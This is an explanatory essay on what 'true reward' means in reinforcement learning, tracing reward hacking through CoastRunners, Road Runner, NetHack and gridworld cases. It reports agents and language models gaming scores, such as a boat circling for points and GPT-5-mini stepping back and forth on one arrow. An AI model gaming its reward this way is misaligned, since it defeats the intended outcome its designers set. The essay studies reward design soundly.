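# Is a game's score a true reward? Scores, designers' intentions and learned reward models

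## What "true reward" means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a number called the reward. Researchers have applied it to video games, simulated robots and the language models behind chatbots. Someone has to supply the reward, and in a video game the obvious candidate is the score, the points that the game awards under its own rules. Many other tasks, such as giving a helpful answer to a question, have no score. For these, researchers often train a second neural network, called a learned reward model, on people's judgements of good and bad behaviour and use its output as the reward.

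Learned reward models make mistakes, and researchers can find out how serious these are by learning a reward model for a game that already has a score. Researchers who do this often call the score the "true reward", which suggests that the learned reward model is a fallible copy of it. Whether that is right depends on what "true" means, and researchers use the word in two ways.

### Agents, policies and returns

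The agent is the learner, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each time step, the agent receives an observation (in a video game, the picture on the screen) and picks an action (a joystick move). The environment then returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. An episode is one play-through from start to finish.

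The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Researchers often count later rewards for less. They pick a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiply a reward that lies t steps ahead by γ to the power t, which gives

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps ahead adds 7.29 to the return. Chance usually affects an episode, so a policy has an expected return, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase that return.

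Textbooks describe this as the pursuit of a goal. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) says that a reward signal "defines the goal of the agent". In *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the agent's goal is to choose the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. These definitions describe the agent's problem adequately but don't explain where the reward function came from. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) pointed out that the standard mathematics determines which behaviour is best for a given reward function but doesn't describe how anyone arrived at that function.

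### From a wish to a training signal

Parcel Street is a small invented game in which a courier starts at the first of five houses with five parcels, one of them urgent, and has 40 steps. The designer wants every house to have its parcel at the end. This is the intended outcome, which means what the people who set the task want to happen, whether or not anyone has written it down.

A learning algorithm cannot work directly from what the designer wants, so the designer writes a scoring rule. The courier earns 10 points each time it sets an ordinary parcel down on a doorstep, and 30 for the urgent one. This is a written reward, one that follows from an explicit rule a person can read. The rule already leaves out part of what the designer wants, because it doesn't cover picking a parcel up again.

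A program then has to apply the rule to compute the score, and the program may have a bug. Suppose it counts the 10 points for the last house's ordinary parcel twice. A courier that serves all five houses earns 4 × 10 + 30 = 70 points under the rule, but the screen shows 80.

A researcher now trains an agent on the game and caps each reward at 1, because learning algorithms are sensitive to the size of rewards. The training reward is the number the algorithm receives after any clipping, rescaling or added bonuses. The cap makes the urgent parcel worth no more than the others. It also hides the bug, since 10 and 20 both become 1.

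| What the courier does in 40 steps | Houses with a parcel at the end | Points under the written rule | Points the program computes | Sum of training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves each house once | 5 of 5 | 70 | 80 | 5 |
| Sets one ordinary parcel down at the first house 20 times, lifting it again in between | at most 1 of 5 | 200 | 200 | 20 |

The second courier comes out ahead on every number but leaves at least four houses with nothing. The rule is at fault, because the second courier would still win by 200 to 70 if the bug were fixed and the cap removed.

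Reward hacking means getting high reward through behaviour that fails to achieve the intended outcome. It is also called specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it simply flipped the block over. The best-known case is a racing boat that circles to collect points. Reward hacking differs from cases where the reward is correct but the agent still learns the wrong goal. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching a coin that is always at the right-hand end of a level may simply learn to run right.

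In real projects, different people often control different steps. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *REALab* that rewards are used both to evaluate a policy and to give it something to learn from. The environment's designer chooses the rewards used for evaluation, while the agent's designer chooses those used for learning and may add auxiliary rewards to help it learn. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, make nearly the same distinctions, between the intended task, the implemented reward function and the reward the agent observes. They also say that these distinctions usually remain theoretical because of the assumption that a designer can assign rewards so that collecting the most reward amounts to completing the task.

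### The score as a yardstick

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on rewards learned from people's comparisons of short video clips. They reported the results in terms of each task's "true reward", meaning the reward built into the Atari game or simulated robot task. This usage is reasonable, because measuring how much worse an agent does when it cannot see the reward requires a reward that researchers can hide from the agent and then use to score it.

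A well-trained agent should do well on a reward function if that function generates the person's preferences, so that the person always prefers the clip with the higher total reward. Christiano and colleagues did not think this condition held for all of their tasks in their original form. The standard robot tasks subtract reward for large torques, the turning forces at the joints, and a person watching a clip cannot see a torque. They judged these reward functions poor representatives of human preferences, so they removed the penalty before using the functions as the "true" reward.

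A year later, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) put the word "true" in quotation marks, saying that Atari games provide "well-specified 'true' reward functions". Later the paper drops the quotation marks and lists, among the possible sources of error, a misalignment between "the true (Atari) reward function and the human's reward function". That phrase grants that the human has a reward function too, but calls only the Atari one true. The paper's example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the human judges penalised the character's death and the Atari score does not. When the score is the standard, that difference counts as an error in the learned reward, even though most people who play the game would agree with the judges.

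### The designer's preferences as the truth

Theoretical work uses the phrase differently. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, define the true reward function as the one that expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes. They argue that these preferences are too complex to write down exactly, so an agent optimises a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended outcome. Their proxies include both a hand-written count of the unit tests that code passes and a neural network fitted to people's choices. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They also contrast a proxy with a true reward, and open with the boat as an example.

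This second use dates from the same year as Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments, when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that a robot should treat the reward its designer wrote as "an observation about the intended reward, rather than the definition". In their example, an engineer, Alice, expects her robot to meet grass and dirt, so she writes a reward for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass where possible. Then the robot meets lava, which she had not considered, and her reward function gives it an arbitrary value. The reward she wrote produces good behaviour on every terrain she considered, but a reward function that also penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour there, so her tests could not have distinguished the two.

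In this sense, nobody can look up the true reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents tiny chessboard-like worlds, each with a reward that the agent sees and a hidden "performance function" that measures how well it does what the designers want. In one of them, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. The hidden function also subtracts 5 points if the agent leaves a box against a wall, where it is stuck, and 10 if it leaves the box in a corner. The researchers could write this function down because the world has only a few dozen cells. In real cases, they add, the function is only implicit in the behaviour the designer hopes for, and neither the designer nor the agent has access to it.

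Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put language models into text versions of the same worlds. One world punishes the agent for crossing a certain tile only when a supervisor is present, though the designers want the same behaviour either way. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden one. The prompts withheld both the goal and the reward structure, so some of that gap may come from guesswork rather than exploitation. Their training runs are better evidence, because training smaller models directly on the visible reward reliably raised it but did not improve the hidden one and sometimes lowered it.

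Experimenters who adopt the second use still need a number to plot, so the two uses start to overlap. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe the true reward as something that underlies the designer's intent and the designer cannot fully specify. In their traffic simulation, where a few self-driving cars help to regulate a stream of human drivers, the proxy is average speed and the "true reward" is the negative of all vehicles' total commute time. Commute time is probably closer than speed to what a city wants from its roads, but it is still a formula that somebody wrote, with no term for collisions or noise. The researchers stipulate that it is the true reward for the experiment, much as Christiano and colleagues did with the Atari score.

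### How the two uses make one mistake

Mixing the two uses of "true reward" leads to an invalid argument: the score is the true reward, and the true reward is what the designer wants, so the score is what the designer wants. Each premise is acceptable in the literature it comes from, but the conclusion does not follow, because "true reward" means the yardstick in the first premise and the designer's preferences in the second.

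Researchers who use a game's score as the true reward assume from the start that the score is sound. They measure agents by that score, so no result of the experiment could count against it. When an agent trained on a learned reward model gets a poor score, they report that it did badly on the true reward. To a reader, this seems to confirm that learned rewards are defective copies of something sound.

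The first use is still legitimate. Krakovna and colleagues observe that when researchers use Atari games to compare learning algorithms, it does not matter whether an agent wins through a loophole. The comparison tests whether an algorithm can achieve a given objective, and finding a clever loophole is a good sign that it can. Problems arise when someone applies the result to a task whose outcome they care about.

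The misconception has three parts, and they can stand or fall separately:

1. The game computes its score without error.
2. The score captures what the designers want.
3. Therefore only learned rewards are proxies.

The first claim is about whether the number follows the rule, and the second is about whether the rule captures the intended outcome. Fixing the double count in Parcel Street makes the first claim true there, but the second is still false. According to Kumar and colleagues, standard reinforcement learning assumes both: that the reward the agent observes always matches the true reward, and that the task as specified completely captures the user's preferences. Their work drops the first assumption and keeps the second. There is some reason to doubt the first even for commercial games. Everitt and colleagues cite a bug in some versions of *Super Mario* that lets a player run arbitrary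 code through a particular sequence of moves, which a capable enough agent could use to set the score directly.

The third claim is an inference from the second. It follows only if written rewards in general, and not just one game's score, capture exactly what their designers want. Much of the research on reward hacking starts from the opposite premise. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lists people's preferences and hand-crafted objectives as two origins of proxy rewards and treats them alike. Ibarz and colleagues refer to true rewards, but they also say explicitly that agents can exploit hard-coded reward functions.

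*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) treats a hand-written reward as the proxy rather than the true reward, and uses people's comparisons of behaviour to correct it where it is too high. On benchmark tasks known for reward hacking, this did substantially better than learning a reward from comparisons alone, so the hand-written reward was useful even though it was wrong.

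## The CoastRunners boat

CoastRunners is a computer game in which speedboats race around a course. The racing-boat example comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a short post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, published in December 2016. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* describes an agent that learned to score highly without finishing the race. The case bears on the claim that a score captures what the designers want. Clark and Amodei report no bug in the scoring, and the game seems to have awarded points according to its rules.

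### What the agent did

Most people think the aim of CoastRunners is to finish quickly, ideally ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. Anyone who races around the course will hit targets on the way, so it was reasonable to expect better racers to score higher. OpenAI's team assumed they would, and included the game in an internal benchmark for measuring how well learning systems perform at racing games.

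The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets again and again. Targets reappear some time after a boat hits them, and the agent timed its circle to arrive just as they came back. It got a high score even though it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

Clark and Amodei report that the agent scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way. The second comparison matters more, because a human average depends on who played and under what conditions. The agents ran on software that OpenAI had released earlier that month. The announcement, OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), reports that people scored only −11, on a scale from −21 to 21, in the software's version of the table-tennis game Pong, because the game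 ran so fast. A 20 percent lead over people might therefore reflect poor human play. But if circling earns more points than completing the course can, even an agent that steers well maximises its score by not finishing.

### The missing numbers

OpenAI did not publish the value of a target, the time it takes to reappear or the length of an episode. Clark and Amodei don't mention whether finishing earns points, or whether fires and crashes reduce the score. They also leave out the learning algorithm, the amount of training, the number of training runs and the number of people behind the human average. Without these figures, nobody can work out how large a change to the scoring would have made the boat finish the race.

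Other material from the time helps only a little. In the Universe announcement, OpenAI reported training agents on several racing games written in Flash, a once-common format for browser games. Training worked after "standard tricks such as reward normalization", which means rescaling the rewards. CoastRunners was probably one of these games, and if so, the training reward was probably a rescaled version of the score. OpenAI also released starter code for training agents. One of its files, *envs.py*, gives Flash games a standard set of five keys and a rate of five frames per second, with an exception only for Neon Race. The file has no settings specific to CoastRunners, and nothing in it shows whether the boat's agent used this code.

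Later accounts have not supplied the missing measurements. Clark (2025) retold the story almost nine years later in a speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, but gave no figures. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, most of them new first-hand accounts from the scientists involved, but for CoastRunners they quote the 2016 post and add no measurements.

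### When circling beats finishing

An example with invented numbers can still show how such a preference arises. Suppose the course has 20 targets worth 100 points each, and a good run hits them all in 64 seconds. The race then ends, so the boat earns 2,000 points in total. A boat circling in the lagoon hits three 100-point targets every 8 seconds. In 64 seconds it completes eight circles and earns 2,400 points, which is 20 percent more.

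A designer who wants boats to finish might add a bonus, B, for crossing the line. In a 64-second episode, finishing beats circling if

2,000 + B > 2,400,

so the bonus must be more than 400 points.

Now let the episode last 120 seconds. The boat that finishes still earns 2,000 points plus the bonus, but the circling boat completes 15 circles and earns 4,500. The bonus must now exceed 2,500 points, although neither the course nor the value of a target has changed. In general, if the course yields S points, each circle yields p points and takes c seconds, and the episode lasts T seconds, finishing beats circling when

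B > p × T/c − S,

with T/c rounded down to a whole number of circles. Every additional circle that fits into the episode adds p to the bonus required. If the episode has no time limit and later points count in full, no bonus is large enough.

Even the 2,500-point figure is too optimistic, because it comes from comparing only two plans. A boat can also circle first and finish later within the 120 seconds. The table leaves out the time needed to enter and leave the lagoon.

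| Plan (all numbers invented) | Points in a 64-second episode | Points in a 120-second episode |
|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 2,000 + B | 2,000 + B |
| Circle throughout | 2,400 | 4,500 |
| Circle for 56 seconds, then finish | not enough time | 4,100 + B |

In the longer episode, circling and then finishing earns 2,100 more points than finishing at once, whatever the size of the bonus. With a bonus of 3,000, the boat would therefore circle seven times and cross the line at the last moment. It would finish the race, but people also wanted it to finish quickly.

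To get the boat to finish promptly, the designer has to penalize delay. The bonus could shrink by more than 300 points every 8 seconds, since the boat gains 300 points by circling once more in that time. Discounting later rewards has a similar effect. With a discount factor of 0.99 per second, a bonus of about 4,060 points makes finishing at once the best of these plans, however long the episode lasts. This assumes that the targets on the course come at even intervals and that the boat receives each circle's points at the end of the circle.

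The layout of the course matters as much as the value of the points. If the lagoon's targets took 12 seconds to reappear, a boat could complete only five circles in 64 seconds, for 1,500 points, and finishing would score more even without a bonus. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had stood elsewhere or the course had no lagoon. They conclude that a reward function cannot be judged apart from its environment. The length of the episode is also part of that environment. With the slower targets, a 120-second episode has time for ten circles, worth 3,000 points, so circling would again score more than finishing.

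### A boat race with known numbers

Leike and colleagues built a tiny version of CoastRunners for their gridworlds, and its rewards are public. The boat moves one cell at a time around a track of eight cells, four of which have an arrow pointing clockwise. It gets 3 points each time it enters an arrow cell in the arrow's direction and loses 1 point per step. The hidden performance function is clockwise movement minus anticlockwise movement.

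A full lap takes eight steps and passes four arrows, so it earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points. A boat that steps on and off a single arrow earns 3 points every two steps and loses 2 for the steps, which also comes to 4 points in eight steps. The rewards arrive at the same times, so even with discounting this reward favours neither behaviour, unlike the CoastRunners score, which favoured circling.

A written reward can lead to the wrong behaviour even when it doesn't favour that behaviour over the right one. According to *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), an agent trained on this neutral reward alone discovers the back-and-forth trick by itself. A two-move habit is probably easier to stumble on than an eight-move lap. The researchers needed agents that drove properly as a starting point for their experiments, so they trained those on the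 hidden measure instead.

### Errors in the retellings

In the original account, the points were the game's own, and OpenAI used the score unchanged. People often get details of the story wrong, and the most consequential error is to say that researchers added the points. In their 2020 article for DeepMind, Krakovna and colleagues wrote that the agent "was given a shaping reward for hitting green blocks". A shaping reward is extra reward for intermediate steps, which researchers add to make a task easier to learn. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives much the same version, in which the agent receives reward for hitting intermediate targets as an incentive to complete laps quickly.

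OpenAI's mistake was to trust a score that someone else had written for human players. If the team had added the target points itself, the case would warn against tampering with a sound reward, and the remedy would be to remove them. But removing them from CoastRunners would take away the only source of points that Clark and Amodei describe. The boat is therefore better evidence against treating scores as true rewards than the shaping version suggests. The shaping description fits the gridworld race more closely, since researchers chose its arrow rewards themselves. Several of those researchers, including Krakovna and Leike, later worked on the 2020 article, which may be how the two cases became mixed.

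Another error is to call CoastRunners an Atari game. Dharna and colleagues do this and group it with the titles in the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard collection of Atari 2600 games for AI research. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), which accompanies a textbook on value alignment, makes the same error, though it correctly names Universe as the platform. Universe did include Atari games, which may explain the confusion, but OpenAI listed Flash games as a separate class and used those in its racing experiments. The distinction affects how a score becomes a training reward, because Universe took Atari scores from the game's memory but used a neural network to read Flash scores off the screen.

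Clark's retelling also differs from the post he co-wrote. In his speech, the three targets in a lagoon become one "high-score barrel" at the centre of the course, and the boat sets itself on fire so that it can run over the barrel again. In the 2016 post, he and Amodei described the fires as mishaps that the high score outweighed. The post is safer to rely on, since they wrote it while they were working with the agent. The version that differs most is an annotation in *Incident 65*, the entry on this case in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. It describes CoastRunners as a plane racing game in which the agent flew around an island.

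### Whose intention counts

In Parcel Street, one designer wrote a rule to get what they wanted. In CoastRunners, one group of people wrote the scoring rule, another set the agent's task, and human players had their own aims.

The game's makers decided that targets would earn points, but their reason is uncertain. JoriGames' *Coast Runners*, a web portal's page for what appears to be the same game, describes nine circuits and gives the aim as reaching the finish line first, with no mention of targets or points. The description is the portal's rather than the makers', but it fits the usual purpose of a racing game. If the makers expected people to race anyway, they may have added the points for variety. A lagoon full of reappearing targets would then be a harmless detour, and the score would do everything the makers wanted it to do.

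OpenAI's team used the score for a different purpose. They were building a benchmark, so they needed better racers to score higher. Their intended outcome is the one that matters here because they set the agent's task. Circling counts as reward hacking because it earned a high score without achieving that outcome. This would be true even if the game's makers had meant players to collect points that way in the lagoon.

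Players can choose their own aims. A player who wants to win the race will ignore the lagoon, but one who wants the highest score might circle in it and regard the agent's method as good play. Some people argue on these grounds that the agent did nothing wrong.

Whether the CoastRunners score captures what the designers want therefore depends on which designers are meant. It may capture what the game's designers wanted, but it did not capture what the benchmark's designers wanted. A score that suits its original purpose can be a faulty proxy when someone uses it for another.

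### Why people still race

Human players see the same points on the screen, yet OpenAI expected the vast majority of them to try to complete the course. Dharna and colleagues say this is because people can keep a hierarchy of goals in mind. A player understands that the targets are worth hitting but that the race comes first. Much of this understanding comes from outside the game, since people know what a race is and have played other racing games. They can also see rival boats heading for a finish line, and they may enjoy winning more than getting a high score.

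The agent had none of this background. When releasing Universe, OpenAI described a standard training run in which an agent starts from scratch and acts randomly through tens of millions of trials, learning to repeat whatever happened to bring reward. The CoastRunners agent's only indication of what mattered was the score, which for a human player is one piece of information about how the game is going. Leike and colleagues raise the same difficulty about their gridworld, asking how an agent could know that stepping back and forth is a less valid way to earn reward than driving round the track.

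Clark and Amodei suggested supplying the missing knowledge through human feedback, or by having the agent imitate people's play, which would teach it to finish the race. They also proposed training the agent on many similar games so that it could infer a "common sense" reward for a new one. They warned that this inference could be wrong. For example, an agent that has played many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving it as a minor matter even where the stakes are much higher.

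Language models provide a partial test of this explanation because their training text contains a lot about races. Çağatan and Zhao included the boat race among the text gridworlds they gave to models without stating the aim. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which reasons at length before acting, inferred that it was on a circuit and completed laps. It averaged 48.42 on the hidden measure in 50-step episodes, where 50 would mean moving clockwise at every step. GPT-5-mini averaged 12.66. In one episode it began stepping on and off a single arrow after step 36, and continued even though it had written in its reasoning that it was going back and forth.

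More computation did not close the gap, as GPT-5-mini reached 21.2 at its highest effort setting. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a sister model, rose from −9.06 to 21.96 when it was instructed to complete laps, but it still scored well below the Thinking version, which had to infer that aim. General knowledge of races is evidently not enough, since a model also has to recognise that it is in a race and keep driving.

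These results do not show a model giving up reward for the sake of the race. Perfect laps and perfect back-and-forth stepping would each earn about 25 points in 50 steps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, the model that raced, earned 24.07, while GPT-5-mini earned only 9.43. A CoastRunners player who finishes the course does give up points compared with the agent's method. Some players may do so because they care more about the race, but others may never have found the lagoon. OpenAI did not report whether the people in its comparison knew about it.

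## Scores that rise without progress in the game

Game makers can assume that players already know the aim, as people who race in CoastRunners do, so they don't have to convey it through points. Points show players at once that something was worth doing, and give those who will never win a reason to try again. The documentation for NetHack, a dungeon game first released in 1987, distinguishes winning from scoring. The manual page that Debian, a version of Linux, distributes with the game gives instructions for winning, "as opposed to merely playing to beat other people's high scores".

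An agent trained on a game's score has no goal other than a high score. Its score can rise without progress in the game if the game gives points repeatedly for the same thing, if it gives points for early achievements that stand in for a distant goal, or if the score leaves out something that players care about.

### Points that an agent can collect again

In CoastRunners, the boat scored repeatedly by hitting the same three targets, which kept reappearing. In Road Runner, an Atari game in which a coyote chases a bird along a desert road, an agent can also score repeatedly by replaying part of a level. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) described agents that learned to get the bird killed. Dying at the right moment sent it back to repeat part of the first level, where the agent could score more than on the second.

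Saunders and colleagues treated deaths on the first level as accidents to prevent. A person watched the agent and blocked fatal actions, then a neural network trained on that person's decisions took over. This reduced the deaths but didn't eliminate them, because the agent could still find, by chance, ways of dying that the network failed to recognise. The game's scoring had not changed, so the agent still gained points from any death the network failed to block.

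### Early achievements that stand in for winning

A NetHack hero explores a dungeon of more than 50 levels, and the program generates a new dungeon for each game. To win, the hero must fetch the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom, carry it back up, cross five more levels and offer it to a god, who makes the hero a demigod. Players call this ascension. If the hero dies, the player has to start a new game.

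A program can easily detect an ascension, so a researcher could give a reward of 1 for ascending and 0 for everything else. But a learning algorithm improves a policy by comparing better episodes with worse ones, and if every episode returns 0, no action looks better than any other. In *The NetHack Learning Environment*, Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) turned NetHack into a test bed for reinforcement learning and counted 863,918,816 simulated heroes who died in the process. All of those games would have returned 0 if the only reward were for ascension.

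They therefore recommended NetHack's own score for comparing agents, calling it "a sensible proxy for incremental progress", but doubted that an agent trained to maximise it would learn to win. The scoring rules help to explain this doubt. O'Donnell (2003), in *scor-343.txt*, lists the points a hero earns during play, and another copy of the list, *Calculation of player's score in NetHack 3.4*, gives those added at the end. Both describe version 3.4.3, and details may differ in the later versions that researchers use.

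| What the hero does | Points |
|---|---|
| Kills a monster | 4 for each experience point the monster is worth |
| Identifies a potion by drinking it | 10 |
| Finishes with more gold than at the start | 1 per extra coin, less 10 percent if the hero dies |
| Reaches a new deepest level | 50, plus 1,000 for each level from 21 to 30 |
| Ascends | Doubles the score so far |

Killing a monster worth 13 experience points earns 52 points, slightly more than reaching a new level near the top of the dungeon. The hero earns points for depth only once per level, while new monsters keep arriving. A hero who reaches level 50 collects only 49 × 50 + 10,000 = 12,450 points for depth. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) report in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* that the average winning score in a sample of 20,000 human games was 6.98 million. Depth accounts for less than 1 percent of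 that average, even after doubling.

Because ascending doubles the hero's points, the bonus depends on how many the hero has already collected: 20,000 points earn another 20,000, and 2 million earn another 2 million. A hero who can survive safely therefore scores more by continuing to collect points and ascending late, much as the boat with a finishing bonus did best by circling first.

Küttler and colleagues' agents did not always get deeper into the dungeon when they scored higher. Agents playing monks, one of the game's types of hero, reached dungeon level 5.4 on average when they trained on the score, and level 5.5 with lower scores when they trained on a reward for seeing new parts of the dungeon. Küttler and colleagues explain that a hero who avoids fights gains experience more slowly, and the game then sends weaker monsters. Some human players avoid fighting early on for this reason.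 An agent that kills everything for points may be making the later game harder for itself.

### Scores that leave out what players care about

Death ends a NetHack game for good, but it hardly affects the points already earned. *Scoring*, a chapter of the game's guidebook, explains that a hero who dies keeps about 90 percent of the gold they would have kept by quitting. An agent that dies mainly loses the points it might have earned later. The human judges of Montezuma's Revenge penalised death although the Atari score did not, and a person watching Road Runner would probably object to the deliberate deaths too.

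Pets are another example. A NetHack hero starts with a kitten or a little dog, and pets add to the score only if the hero escapes the dungeon or ascends. In the 2021 challenge that Hambro and colleagues describe, one agent killed its pet in 1,441 of at most 12,288 games. An agent that never escapes or ascends loses no pet points by killing its pet, though doing so can have other drawbacks in the game.

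An omission like this makes an agent indifferent to what the score leaves out, but doesn't give it a reason to do harm. The indifference becomes a problem when the agent can gain points by sacrificing what was left out. In Road Runner, the missing penalty for death mattered because dying gave the agent access to a stretch of road where it could score more points.

Expert NetHack players care about things that don't raise the score or even lower it. Some try to win, or "ascend", with as few points as possible. Winning scores range from the low hundreds of thousands to tens of millions, so the score of a won game mainly measures something other than winning. NetHackWiki's *Z-score* describes a ranking that players use because score is "not a reliable measure of ability". It gives 1 point for a player's first ascension in a role such as wizard or priest, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third,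 and so on. Three ascensions as a wizard earn 1.83 points, while ascensions in three different roles earn 3.

### The 2021 NetHack Challenge

In 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS hosted a competition to build an agent that could win NetHack. Entrants could train an agent or write a program by hand, and they competed for $20,000 in prizes. The organisers ranked entries first by the number of wins, called ascensions, because winning was the intended outcome, then by median score and then by mean score. No entry ascended, so the median score decided the ranking.

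The winner's median score was 5,300, which Hambro and colleagues describe as only just above a beginner's score. The average winning human game scored about 1,300 times as much. The winner did much better with strong heroes, though it was still a long way from ascension. One in 20 of its Valkyries scored more than 30,000, and one in 20 reached dungeon level 10, though usually not in the same game.

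Using the median created another incentive. Suppose an entry plays five games and scores 400, 900, 2,000, 8,000 and 30,000. Its median is 2,000. Raising the 30,000 to 300,000 would not change the median, but raising the 900 to 2,500 would lift it to 2,500. The organisers also assigned the hero's role, so every entry had to play weak heroes such as tourists and healers. Teams therefore had much more reason to work on keeping weak heroes alive for a few more points than on sending strong heroes deeper.

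Hambro and colleagues found both effects in the game records. Some entries ended a game once it had passed a certain score, to save time for the remaining games. Others kept the hero on the top levels of the dungeon, where the monsters are weaker. This is probably part of why so many heroes starved, since a hero who doesn't explore runs out of food. Hambro and colleagues concluded that many teams had pursued score at the expense of progress towards ascension.

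### Learned agents and hand-written programs

Dharna and colleagues describe this episode as a case of machine learning, in which many high-scoring agents "learned" to camp on the early levels and kill monsters there, and had no information that anyone objected. That description doesn't fit the competition results well, because hand-written programs took the top three places overall. The best of them had a median score nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural network track.

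The winner of the neural track, from a team called RAPH, combined a trained network with hand-written rules. The network controlled how the agent fought when a monster came near. At all other times, the rules determined where it went, what it ate and what it carried.

| Entry | How it chose its actions | What the game records suggest |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAscend, first overall | Hand-written program | Some strong heroes went down to level 10 |
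| Second overall | Hand-written program | Ended games early |
| RAPH, first in the neural track | Learned fighting, hand-written rules for the rest | Kept to the first level and ended games early |
| Third in the neural track | Used a neural network; team not identified | Kept to the first level |

RAPH's exploration rules were hand-written, so its programmers almost certainly decided that the hero should stay on the first level. The third-placed neural entry may have learned to stay there, or its makers may have confined it. Hambro and colleagues call the restriction "intentional", which favours the second explanation, but they do not say how that entry came to behave as it did. Agents trained on this score do not always stay on the first level. Küttler and colleagues' monks usually went well below it, and one reached level 11.

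The challenge is therefore weaker evidence than the retelling suggests about what learning algorithms discover by themselves, but stronger evidence that the problem lies in the score. Unlike the boat's agent, the competitors knew the aim of the game, and they still designed their entries to score points because points decided the ranking. Giving an agent the same knowledge, or replacing reinforcement learning with hand-written programs, would not remove that incentive.

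The teams broke no rules in trying to rank highly, but the organisers wanted progress towards ascension. Hambro and colleagues therefore proposed changing the measure, perhaps to one that credits a series of set achievements.

### A progress measure built from human games

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of games for testing language models, and NetHack is the hardest of them. Because people win NetHack with very different scores, *BALROG* replaces the in-game score with an estimate of how often human players win after getting as far as the agent did.

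They started from a large set of recorded human games, noting the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level in each game and whether the player ascended. Experience level measures how strong the hero has become through fighting and other feats. For each dungeon level, they calculated the proportion of players reaching it who went on to win, and they did the same for each experience level. An agent's progress is the higher of its two figures:

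progress = max(chance of winning given dungeon level, chance of winning given experience level)

Starting a game counts as 0 percent progress and ascending as 100 percent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 recorded players reached dungeon level 10 and 50 of them (5 percent) won. Another 800 reached experience level 8, and 64 of them (8 percent) won. An agent that reaches both levels has made 8 percent progress, the higher of the two rates.

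This fixes much of what went wrong in 2021. An agent gets credit for a level only once. It can still raise its experience level by camping, but each new level takes more experience than the last, so killing weak monsters soon does little to raise it. The credit also depends on how closely an achievement is related to winning. OpenAI's o1-preview made the most progress of the models Paglieri and colleagues tested, averaging about 1.5 percent, and several models got 0.

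The percentages describe human players, though, who have usually gathered armour, weapons and experience by the time they reach dungeon level 11. An agent can get there without them. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) reports a game in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 dug straight down to dungeon level 11 while still at experience level 1, and died with 576 points. BALROG's formula would give this hero the same credit for depth as a well-equipped human player at level 11. Because the formula takes the higher of the depth and experience figures, the result would not show that the hero's experience was worth 0 percent. The in-game score has the same weakness on a smaller scale, since depth, at 50 points per level, would account for 500 of the 576 points.

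Taking the lower of the two figures would have given that hero nothing, but it would also penalise players who avoid fighting on purpose. Depth can mislead in other ways. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) points out that the dungeon has side branches, such as the Gnomish Mines, and that a hero may need to go back to earlier levels. A hero can gain depth in a branch that doesn't lead to the Amulet. On the way back up with the Amulet, which is a large part of the game, the deepest level reached stays the same, so the measure changes only if the hero gains experience levels or ascends.

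The percentages also come from players who were mostly not trying to raise them. An agent trained on this measure could learn to dig as fast as possible, and depth would then be a much weaker predictor of its chance of winning. Other ways of weighting achievements also have gaps. *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark set in a survival game, gives finding food a weight of 1, farming and staying healthy 2 each, and cooking a variety of meals 3. Each term is capped, so an agent can't collect it forever, and finding food can't outweigh cooking. But the first three terms have a combined weight of 5, so an agent can still do well on survival without ever cooking.

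### How researchers score NetHack agents in 2026

Researchers now often train agents on the score but evaluate them on something else. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* uses the change in the in-game score as the reward at each step, but measures success mainly by BALROG's progress metric. The score provides the frequent rewards that training needs, and the evaluation can show whether the extra points got the agent further in the game.

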